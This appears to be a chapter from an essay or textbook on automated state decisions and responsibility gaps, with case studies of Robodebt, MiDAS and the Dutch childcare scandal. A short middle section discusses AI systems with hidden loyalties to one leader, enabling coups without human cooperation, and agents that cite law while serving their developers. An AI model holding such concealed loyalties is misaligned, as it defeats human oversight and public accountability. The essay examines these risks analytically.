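The rule has two weaknesses. First, a legislature that wants to automate a penalty can comply by removing the discretion from the statute. The job seekers would have been no better off if the Australian Parliament had never introduced that discretion, because officials would have been legally required to cancel their payments regardless of their circumstances. Second, the severity of a decision makes no difference under section 35a, so a legislature could in principle authorise software to order deportations if the law left no choice about whom to deport.

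### A non-delegable core?

In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) propose a limit that takes severity into account. They think states may not delegate a decision to software if it determines fundamental rights, exercises coercive power, has irreversible consequences, or requires moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They call such decisions the *non-delegable core*. In their view, a human must take part in making each one, and supervising from a distance or reviewing the results is not enough.

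The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues instead base their case against handing authority to software on accountability, and do not claim that software decides badly. They argue that there must be an identifiable person whom others can sanction or remove, and that the chain of authorisation must end with a human decision-maker. They add that better software makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to question and easier to defer to. Using a second AI system to check the first only makes the chain longer.

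This is a good argument for having an accountable person, but it does not show that the person must take part in every decision. Engin and colleagues' own model of accountability is the minister who answers to parliament for everything done under her authority, though she is absent from nearly all of those decisions. If she can answer for ten thousand officials she has never met, they need to explain why she could not answer for a program. Automation need not break the chain of authorisation either, since a speeding fine can be traced back from the camera to the police, the statute, the legislature and the voters.

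Engin and colleagues consider the objection that decisions made by software are really human decisions, because people wrote its rules. They reply that core decisions are by definition those for which rules written in advance are inadequate. That is true of decisions that require moral judgment that can't be specified in advance, but not of every coercive decision. A speeding fine, for example, is coercive, but a rule written in advance can settle it. Either the core rules out fully automatic speed cameras, or coercion alone does not put a decision in it. They therefore give an argument for including decisions that need judgment in the core, but largely assume that merely coercive decisions belong there too.

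Accountability after a mistaken strike comes too late for anyone it killed. This is a strong reason to require a check before an irreversible decision takes effect. Whether a human has to carry out that check depends partly on whether people catch the errors that software makes.

The proposal also helps with patterns that nobody could see in a single case. Engin and colleagues want institutions to monitor automated decisions continuously and to have the power to correct any problems they find. An official doing that monitoring might have noticed the unlawful Australian cancellations sooner.

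### Enforcers who can refuse

People in coercive institutions can also refuse to carry out orders. David Hume observed that even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to lead his soldiers by their opinions. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Rulers who expect such refusals have a reason not to give certain orders.

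In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI could remove this limit. Anyone who wants to seize power today, or keep it illegally, needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. If AI systems could do their jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would need far fewer people. Davidson and his co-authors worry both about systems that are openly loyal to one leader and about those with secret loyalties that someone built in before the government started using them.

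A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. Suppose an unlawful order requires 300 officials, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The probability that nobody does is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

There is therefore about a 95% chance that at least one official will reveal the order, although each is almost certain to keep quiet. If 300 copies of one program replace the officials, the copies will tend to behave alike, so the chance that the order is revealed could be close to the chance that a single official would reveal it. The calculation exaggerates the difference, because real officials also copy one another, and fear may keep all of them silent.

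Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, and officials sometimes refuse to do what the law requires. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a school that a federal court had ordered to desegregate. Machines that carried out the court's order would have served those students better. But President Eisenhower was able to overcome the governor's refusal by sending federal troops to escort the students in. If every soldier and police officer were a machine that obeyed one leader, nobody could respond in a comparable way to that leader's unlawful orders.

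### Machines that refuse

An alternative is to build machines that refuse too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that would commit crimes out of loyalty to whoever controls them. They argue that the law could impose duties on AI agents without giving them rights, and that this matters especially when the agents exercise government power.

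In the Australian case, a language-model agent that compared its instructions with the current statute might have refused to keep cancelling payments automatically. It could have done so without feeling anything for the job seekers, provided it read the law correctly.

Obedience to law protects against fewer abuses than conscience does. East German law allowed border guards to shoot people fleeing to the West. A guard could deliberately miss, which a law-following machine might have refused to do. A ruler who controls the legislature can also change the law to permit an order before giving it.

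The opposite objection is that a machine that refuses exercises power that nobody elected it to have. Laws are often unclear, so an agent that follows the law must sometimes decide what the law is. If it wrongly refuses to collect a tax that an elected parliament has passed, the developers who trained it have in effect overruled the parliament. Lazar makes a similar point about today's chatbot companies. They say their restrictions align the models with human values, but the restrictions also govern what users can do.

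Refusing is usually less dangerous than commanding, because it leaves other people free to act. If an agent declines to send a debt notice, an official can still send it. Legislators could also decide themselves when agents must refuse, require every refusal to be public, and let a court overrule it. These rules would largely answer Lazar's questions about how power is used and by whom. They would not deal with secret loyalties, since an agent could cite the law while protecting its developer's interests. Officials are also only free to act if the government still employs people who can do the work. Once it has dismissed them, it can no longer consider its software's objection and reject it, because nobody is left to carry out the order.

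## Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

An agency that has replaced its officials with software may also struggle to find anyone to blame when the software makes a serious mistake. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that if the software learns, nobody may be to blame. The paper gave the debate its name. A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

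### Control and foresight

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and whoever switches it on takes control of something she can predict. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people who light candles have no reason to expect explosions.

A machine that learns can change its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because it depended on what the lift had learned in that building. Some machines learn by trial and error while in use, so they cannot learn without making errors. If the machine is a neural network, engineers cannot read what it has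 learned and can only test how it behaves.

Robert Sparrow built on this idea in *Killer robots*. Together, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she could control what caused it and foresee what it would do.
2. The people who design and use a system that learns can neither control nor foresee what it does in a particular case.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
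4. So nobody is responsible for the harm it causes in such a case.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. So it is wrong to use weapons that learn and choose their own targets.

Matthias argues only for the first four steps. He thought it unrealistic to expect society to give up machines that learn, and it is Sparrow who concludes that using them is wrong.

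Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but nobody ordered or intended the attack. Sparrow thinks that blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. He also thinks it would be unfair to blame a commander for a target that the machine chose.

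Sparrow gives two reasons for the fifth step. The first is respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, we treat them like vermin, and their families never learn who killed them or why. The second is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying those responsible. He accepts that every war includes some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that make this the normal result. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody decides whom they will kill.

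Matthias and Sparrow support the second step in different ways. Matthias relies only on people's inability to predict the machine. Sparrow makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently autonomous machine acts for its own ends, so its actions are no longer anyone else's. His argument therefore applies only to a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not autonomous enough to be responsible itself, and it is unclear whether such a machine is possible. Unpredictability alone does not make an action the machine's own, since dice are unpredictable too.

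### A missing culprit and an unknown one

Sometimes a culprit exists but is hard to identify. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), give the example of someone who steps in chewing gum on the pavement. Whoever dropped the gum is responsible but long gone.

In other cases, so many people contributed that it is difficult to say who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the *problem of many hands*. Lauwaert and Oimann's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the ship's design was also at fault. Several people were responsible, so there was no responsibility gap.

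The unlawful Australian payment cancellations look much more like the ferry than like Matthias's lift. The program followed a fixed rule that anyone with access could have compared with the new statute. Different people had changed the law, run the computer system and supervised the payments, so it may be hard to divide the responsibility among them, but the software did not make the error impossible to foresee.

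### Four gaps

Even when someone is to blame, the person affected may not get what she wants from him. In a 2021 paper, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine. The table illustrates them with a benefits agency.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A carefully tested program invents a debt in a way that nobody could have foreseen |
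| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in what happened | The official who approved the debt cannot tell the claimant why she owes it |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | The agency tells a parliamentary committee that the program is a trade secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | The programmers expect officials to catch errors, and the officials assume that the programmers have removed them |

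Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with culpability. The other gaps can arise without a machine that learns. In Mr Pintarich's case the software was only a template, but there was a gap in moral accountability because the official who had sent his letter could not explain its crucial sentence.

Closing one gap may leave the others open. If the agency dismissed the manager who bought the program, the claimant would have someone to blame but still no explanation of her debt. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore doubt that a single new law or technical tool can solve the whole problem. The gap in active responsibility matters most for preventing mistakes, because it exists before anything has gone wrong.

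### Choosing to run the risk

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the first step of the argument. They agree that a person is responsible for a harm only if she helped to cause it, could weigh her options, and knew enough about the likely consequences. But they deny that she needs control over everything that follows.

Suppose a man who knows he has epilepsy goes for a drive, has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He cannot control the car during the seizure, and he could not have known it would happen on that journey. We still hold him responsible, because he knew the risk and chose to drive. Lauwaert and Oimann also imagine an officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. Most people would blame the officer, and few would blame the child. Lauwaert and Oimann see no relevant difference between the officer and a commander who launches an autonomous weapon knowing that it may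 kill civilians.

According to this reply, the people who run a program may know very well what kind of mistake to expect even if they cannot predict which mistakes it will make. In the earlier example, about 68% of the people flagged by the fraud program were honest. An agency that knew this and stopped payments to everyone flagged would not know which of them were innocent, but it could hardly claim that it had not foreseen penalising innocent people.

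The same point applies to one of Matthias's own examples, a program that looks for cancer cells in tissue samples. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits. But the programmer did decide roughly how many healthy people the false alarms would frighten, and he can defend that decision if it was the right one.

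Lauwaert and Oimann accept that a responsibility gap remains if nobody could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred. Such cases should become rarer with experience. The first agency whose software searched a relative's bank account without permission might plead ignorance, but an agency could not do so once the same thing had happened at several others.

A harder problem for their reply is that people often take risks for good reasons. The driver with epilepsy seems culpable because he should not have driven. Suppose instead that an agency tests a program thoroughly, finds that it makes half as many mistakes as the officials it would replace, and provides a quick appeal. If the program still wrongly stops someone's payment, it is not obvious that anyone deserves blame. Lauwaert and Oimann say that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, but a surgeon who carefully performs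 a necessary operation has not done wrong if the patient dies. Their argument does show that deploying an unpredictable system can be culpable, but whether it is depends on how large the risk was, who bore it and what the alternative was.

Gong (2025), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, proposes that responsibility should fall mainly on people whose voluntary actions made a situation uncontrollable and who expected to benefit personally from those actions. Gong thinks that every apparent responsibility gap involves at least one such person. The rule works well for a company that sells a program it cannot predict, but less well for public officials, since a commander may launch an autonomous weapon to defend a village and gain nothing personally.

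### Too many people to answer

Maximilian Kiener thinks there is usually too much responsibility rather than too little. His *AI and Responsibility* (2024) is about answerability, not blame. On his view, someone is morally answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every precaution runs over a child. He is not to blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They are entitled to ask what happened and whether he was careful, and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

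Kiener explains this duty with John Gardner's idea that a reason for doing something does not disappear when we fail to do it. A father who breaks a promise to take his children to the beach should take them the next day, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remains after a child has died, and the next best way to act on it includes answering to the parents.

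An accident with an automated system may involve many people in the role a driver would have had. Kiener imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when it detects a gap in the fog. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable, and that adding more contributors would not excuse either of them or reduce their responsibility.

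On this reply, the first two steps of the argument can still be true as claims about blame, but someone is responsible in the sense that Kiener thinks matters most. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke takes a related approach to Sparrow's case and looks for responsibility in the military chain of command rather than in one programmer or commander.

Kiener admits that an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma. Nobody has time to question everyone who worked on a large system, but singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone could volunteer to answer for the system, and others could then fairly hold her responsible. The dilemma is less serious for public authorities, because legislators can require them to name someone in advance. An official who takes a post knowing that she will have to answer for its software cannot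 later complain that she was chosen arbitrarily.

However, people can answer for their own contribution to a decision without being able to explain the decision itself. Carol can explain how she tested her software. If she had written a benefits program, she could explain her testing to a claimant but might not know why the program stopped that claimant's payment. The claimant could question twenty conscientious people and still not learn the reason. Kiener deliberately does not require an answerable person to give a detailed account of what happened. Under his theory, the claimant therefore has someone to question, but the gaps in moral and public accountability remain.

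Kiener anticipates the objection that answerability is not real moral responsibility. He replies that if people reliably answered to those they had harmed, anyone who still saw a responsibility gap would need to explain what blame would add. Danaher's idea of a retribution gap suggests one answer, that victims may want someone to suffer for what happened, though they may not be entitled to that.

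### Does a gap matter?

Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps can exist but are not very worrying. On his account, as Champagne describes it in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), gaps arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. A manufacturer that skips its tests is still to blame for any resulting harm. Companies therefore keep most of their incentive to be careful, and the harms for which nobody is responsible are much like accidents. If Königs is right, the fifth step of the argument loses much of its support.

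Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition. Saying that a calamity was not bad in any way is contradictory, because "calamity" means something bad. He thinks "responsibility gap" also implies something bad, since responsibility is valuable and a gap is a lack of it.

This shows at most that Königs should choose another word. He could say that sometimes nobody is responsible and that this is often acceptable, as it is after an earthquake. According to Matthias himself, if a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars and it falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay, nobody is responsible and society pays for the loss.

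Champagne's other, more substantial objection is that a truly autonomous robot would act independently of its makers, so it would make no difference whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. If so, manufacturers could not make such robots safer by being careful, and holding manufacturers responsible would have no effect. But the objection depends on a very demanding notion of autonomy, and Champagne says that nobody has yet built a robot that meets it. The behavior of the systems that agencies and armies can buy depends heavily on how people trained and tested them. For those systems, Königs's point about incentives holds, provided that someone can detect carelessness and penalize it.

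Lauwaert and Oimann also doubt that a responsibility gap would always matter. In their account, one purpose of holding people responsible is to prevent the same harm from happening again, which a programmer may achieve by repairing the software. Another is to affirm the victim's worth, which they suggest a funeral can also do for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

The dead man's own side will probably hold the funeral, and they never doubted his worth. It is therefore a weak substitute for what the people who killed him owe him and his family, which was Sparrow's concern. Likewise, a claimant who wrongly lost her income would get little comfort from her friends' sympathy if the agency refused to admit that it had wronged her. Lauwaert and Oimann are right that acknowledgement does not require punishment, because an agency can admit a wrong without finding a culprit.

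### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), think the debate has made little progress because it repeats an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and resentment and gratitude are at best a guide to those facts. On the other view, which goes back to a 1962 essay by P. F. Strawson, being responsible just is being someone it is fitting to resent, blame or thank.

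People who base responsibility on facts about the agent can easily imagine a responsibility gap, because they can list the conditions for responsibility and find that nobody meets them. Followers of Strawson think responsibility depends on human practices, which can adapt to new machines. Oimann and Tollon found that writers in the first group disagreed about whether the gap exists, and found nobody in the second group who believed in it.

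Scapegoats are a problem for the view that bases responsibility on our practices. If responsibility depended only on whom people blame, a government could make a junior official responsible for a failed program by persuading the public to blame her. Followers of Strawson reply that blame must also be *fitting*, which is why young children would not become responsible even if most people started blaming them. But they then have to explain what makes blame fitting, and an obvious reason not to blame the official is that she lacked control or knowledge. The two sides may therefore agree in most real cases, for example that a minister who hid bad test results is responsible, but disagree about why.

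*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), also in *Ethics and Information Technology*, calls the existing concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by their names, the first concerns what people can know about responsibility and the second a mismatch in control. The distinction would be useful in practice. An agency that cannot tell who approved a change to its software needs better records, but records will not be enough if the wrong people are in control, as when a supplier can change the program without the agency's consent.

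### The spring gun

Courts faced a simpler version of this problem long before computers, in cases about spring guns, which are firearms rigged to shoot anyone who disturbs a wire attached to the trigger. The owner may be asleep or miles away when the gun fires.

In the English case *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), Holbrook had set a spring gun in his walled tulip garden after thieves stole some of his plants. He put up no warning because he wanted to catch a thief. A neighbour's peahen strayed into the garden, and Bird climbed the wall in daylight to bring it back. The gun shot him near the knee. The court held Holbrook liable, although he had never aimed at Bird or known that he was there.

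In *Katko v Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa reached a similar result for a man who really was a thief. The Brineys owned an empty farmhouse that people kept breaking into. They tied a shotgun to a bed and wired it to the bedroom door, pointing it low enough to hit an intruder's legs. Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the award.

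The Iowa court relied on the principle that an owner may not use a device to do what he could not lawfully do in person. If Mr Briney had been in the bedroom, he could lawfully have shot the intruder only if his own life or safety had been in serious danger, not merely to protect some jars. The house was empty, so the intruder put nobody in danger.

The principle rules out the excuse that a machine made the decision. The Australian officials could not lawfully have cancelled a payment in person without considering the job seeker's circumstances, so they could not lawfully do it through a computer either. The principle also applies to a commander who launches a weapon that he knows cannot recognise surrender. Like the Brineys, he has arranged in advance to attack people he could not lawfully attack himself.

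A warning might have helped Holbrook avoid liability, because eight years before his case an English court had refused compensation to a trespasser who entered a wood knowing that it contained spring guns. A warning gives an automated agency a weaker defence, because claimants who know that its program is faulty still have to apply for benefits, whereas a trespasser can keep out of a wood.

The comparison fails when a system departs from a lawful task. The Brineys' gun did what they had set it up to do. Suppose instead that a commander launches a weapon that has passed extensive tests for recognising surrender, and it bombs surrendering soldiers because of something it learned on the battlefield. Under the principle, the attack is unlawful, since he could not lawfully have carried it out in person. But he did not arrange for the weapon to do this, so the principle does not establish that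 he is to blame.

The principle also only prohibits devices from doing what their owners may not do, without permitting them to do everything their owners may do. For example, a judge may choose between two and four years in prison, but it does not follow that she may let a program choose for her.

### Liability and blame

Even if nobody is to blame for the battlefield error, a person or organisation can still be legally *liable* for it, meaning that they may have to pay compensation or bear some other legal consequence. Under *strict liability*, they have to pay even if they were careful. Many legal systems already hold the keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable. A tiger may be as unpredictable as a learning system, but its owner chose to keep it and is in a better position than the neighbours to pay for the harm.

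A legislature could make a benefits agency strictly liable for every wrongful penalty its software imposed, without requiring proof that anyone had foreseen the mistake. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, and says that a manufacturer who cannot predict a machine's behaviour cannot be held "morally responsible or liable for it". This is too strong as a claim about what legislators can do. His argument could still support the claim that strict liability is unfair to careful manufacturers, although strict liability is often less unfair than leaving the victim to bear the loss.

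Parliament can decide who pays for a wrongful penalty, but it cannot make a careful programmer blameworthy by statute. Criminal punishment usually expresses blame, so imprisoning her without proving she was at fault would be unjust even if the law allowed it. Compensation schemes therefore do not close the culpability gap, though they may be all that a particular victim needs.

Criminal law has long-established doctrines about people who direct others to do harm. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, on the website of IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, mentions these doctrines and recommends Neha Jain's work on how they might apply to autonomous weapons. They fit such weapons imperfectly. Under command responsibility, for example, a commander can be guilty if he should have known that his troops were committing crimes and failed to stop them. But a weapon that cannot form a criminal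 intention arguably commits no crime, so lawyers would have to adapt the doctrine or charge the commander with his own recklessness.

A law that assigns liability does not guarantee that anyone will pay. Matthias told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. Even when a public agency does pay compensation, the money comes from taxpayers, and the managers who chose the program may lose nothing. For liability to make those managers more careful, legislators would also need to give them a personal incentive, for example by making promotion depend on keeping wrongful penalties low.

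### When software takes the blame

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, think that trying to close the gap by rejecting the third step of the argument and holding the software responsible would make matters worse. They define an *ethics sink* as a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have wrongly treated something as a moral agent. For example, a claimant who believes that "the system" decided to cut off her payment may never ask who bought it, set its rules or ignored the complaints.

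Schmitz and Bryson's objection to treating software as a moral agent does not depend on whether it has feelings. A bureaucracy holds its staff responsible through penalties they cannot simply stop caring about, such as losing their jobs or going to prison. Engineers can design a program to respond to penalties, but they or a later operator can also remove that response or delete the program's memory of being punished. Floridi and Sanders had suggested monitoring, modifying or deleting artificial agents that cause harm. Schmitz and Bryson regard this as ordinary maintenance, and compare calling it responsibility to saying that we hold a fly responsible when we swat it.

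They also reject the view that software becomes a moral agent if enough people treat it as one. On that view, companies could shift responsibility to their products by giving them friendly voices and advertising them well. A supplier whose program had wrongly accused thousands of people might even gain from having the program make a public apology.

The evidence on whether people overlook the humans behind automated decisions is mixed. Kneer and Christen's participants held an AI pilot partly responsible for a war crime without excusing the general who had sent it. However, the participants had read about the general, whereas a claimant who receives an automated letter may not know who holds the equivalent position at the agency.

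Schmitz and Bryson argue that ethics sinks result from choices about how to design software and institutions. In a bureaucracy, an official who follows the rules already carries little personal blame, and in return she accepts less freedom to act on her own convictions. In a democracy, this arrangement is legitimate only if responsibility passes upwards to people who answer to elected politicians. They consider it safe to add software if this chain of human responsibility remains complete and the staff who use the software can check that it works.

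They think such checks are possible even if nobody understands the program's internal workings. If a program lists the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether the list is correct. This argument is persuasive for tasks with a visible right answer, but less so for a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime. An official can check the program's record over many cases, but she cannot tell from a defendant's file whether the prediction that keeps him in jail is true.

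For those decisions, the chain of responsibility is complete only if the official whose name is on the letter had the power to reject the prediction and some basis for doing so. Otherwise the agency has only shifted blame from the software to a person who could not have prevented the mistake.

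## What happened when states automated penalties

Australia, the American state of Michigan and the Netherlands all used software to pursue people who had received public benefits, and all three demanded money from many people who did not owe it. Inquiries and lawsuits later recorded who had known about the problems and who could have stopped them. These cases are famous because they went so badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often automated penalties fail, but we can compare their failures with the ones philosophers worry about.

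### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Robodebt scheme instead used the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had declared at the time, the system treated the difference as a sign of overpayment.

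Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. In a simplified version of the rules, the full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and she loses 50 cents of it for every dollar she earns above $100. She earned nothing while on benefits, so she was entitled to all of it. Income averaging gives a different answer:

- Assumed income per fortnight: $26,000 / 26 = $1,000
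- Assumed overpayment per fortnight: ($1,000 − $100) × 0.5 = $450
- Alleged debt: $450 × 13 = $5,850

She declared her income correctly and owes nothing, but the scheme would bill her $5,850 and could add a 10% penalty. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, thought the flaw should have been obvious to senior officials, since many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work.

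The department that ran the payments had compared tax records with benefit records for years, but only to choose files for staff to review. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the overview of the Royal Commission into the scheme, says that staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details. From September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

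In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could expect to raise most debts by averaging. By late January 2017 it had done so for 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Staff had already reviewed the most suspicious files from earlier years, so the remaining discrepancies were less likely to be real debts, which made the base-rate problem worse.

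Lawyers in the department responsible for welfare policy had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) reports that the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people did owe money when officials recalculated their debts properly, so the 433,000 figure overstates how many were innocent. Justice Beach also noted many documented cases of deaths connected with the debts.

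The errors became public in December 2016 and January 2017, when newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and a young man's suicide. By May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The department corrected those debts and did not appeal, but it kept using the method. Officials gave misleading explanations to the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, and ministers later cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. When a woman named Masterton challenged her debt in court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Averaging stopped only after the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that the method could not prove a debt on its own.

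The government promised to refund the money. It agreed to pay a further $112 million in a class action settlement, which the Federal Court approved in 2021. In June 2026, Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. People who made repayments on an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without providing evidence of their losses.

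Holding individuals to account took longer. The Royal Commission referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes its explanation that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence. The anti-corruption commission then began an investigation in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two former officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department while it prepared the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, who according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* included Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan and later became prime minister. It did not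 refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

### MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to find discrepancies between reports from claimants and their employers. In some cases it spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter and treated her as employed in weeks when she had no work, which was much the same mistake as in Robodebt.

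When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information and why she had believed she was entitled to benefits. One of the multiple-choice answers was that she needed the money. If she did not reply within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud without any official considering her case. Many people had stopped claiming by then and no longer checked their online accounts. The agency could demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

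Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of one. These fraud findings would therefore have been unjustified even if every claimant had been overpaid. Officials made a similar assumption under Robodebt when they added a 10% penalty without establishing that the recipient had failed to report a change in her income.

The state later reviewed nearly 63,000 fraud findings from the period up to August 2015. It overturned about 85% of the 40,195 that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that involved staff, or about 44,000 in total. The lower error rate in the second group may mean that staff caught some mistakes, but they may also have handled different kinds of cases.

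Claimants complained, appealed and, in 2015, sued in federal court. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. It settled the lawsuit in 2017 by agreeing to review past cases, and refunded about $21 million. In a separate case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to pay $20 million.

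Another group of claimants sued agency officials personally, along with Fast Enterprises, CSG Government Solutions and SAS Institute, three companies that had worked on the system. In January 2019, a federal appeals court refused to give the officials immunity at that stage from the claim that they had denied people due process. The court assumed for this ruling that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether anyone was liable. The state paid the compensation in *Bauserman*.

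### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a program that learned from past applications to estimate the risk that a new one was incorrect. Officials then examined the applications with the highest risk scores. One of the program's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch data protection authority found the use of this indicator unlawful and discriminatory.

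The program influenced which parents officials investigated, but not how much those parents had to repay. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. If a parent received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share, the authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. Officials believed that the law required this. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, agreed until October 2019, when it ruled that the same law allowed officials to consider whether the demand was proportionate.

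Officials did much of the remaining damage without relying on a risk score. When they suspected fraud at a childminding agency in Eindhoven, they stopped the allowances of about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. They often refused to tell parents which documents were missing. In 2017, an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

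The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. A lawyer for some of the families, the national ombudsman, journalists and two persistent members of parliament made their story public. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021. His party won the election two months later, and he returned as prime minister. Each recognised victim was entitled to at least €30,000, but many waited years for full compensation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority, another public body, €2.75 million. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

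Less automation alone would not have prevented this scandal. Without the risk program, officials might have investigated fewer families with foreign citizenship, but they would still have demanded full repayment from those they investigated. Software that calculated repayments in proportion to what parents had failed to prove would have treated them better than the officials did.

### A camera scheme that recovered from its errors

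Speed cameras in the Australian state of Victoria are generally considered reliable, but they have made serious mistakes. In 2003, a camera on Melbourne's Western Ring Road recorded a 1975 Datsun at 158 kilometres an hour. Tests showed that the car could not go faster than about 117. The government switched off the cameras on that road and refunded or waived about 165,000 fines.

Victoria then required its fixed cameras to take a second, independent measurement of speed. In 2010, it found that cameras on another road, the Hume Freeway, had led to nine wrong fines, and it switched those cameras off too. The following year, the state's auditor-general examined the whole programme and concluded that people could be highly confident in it.

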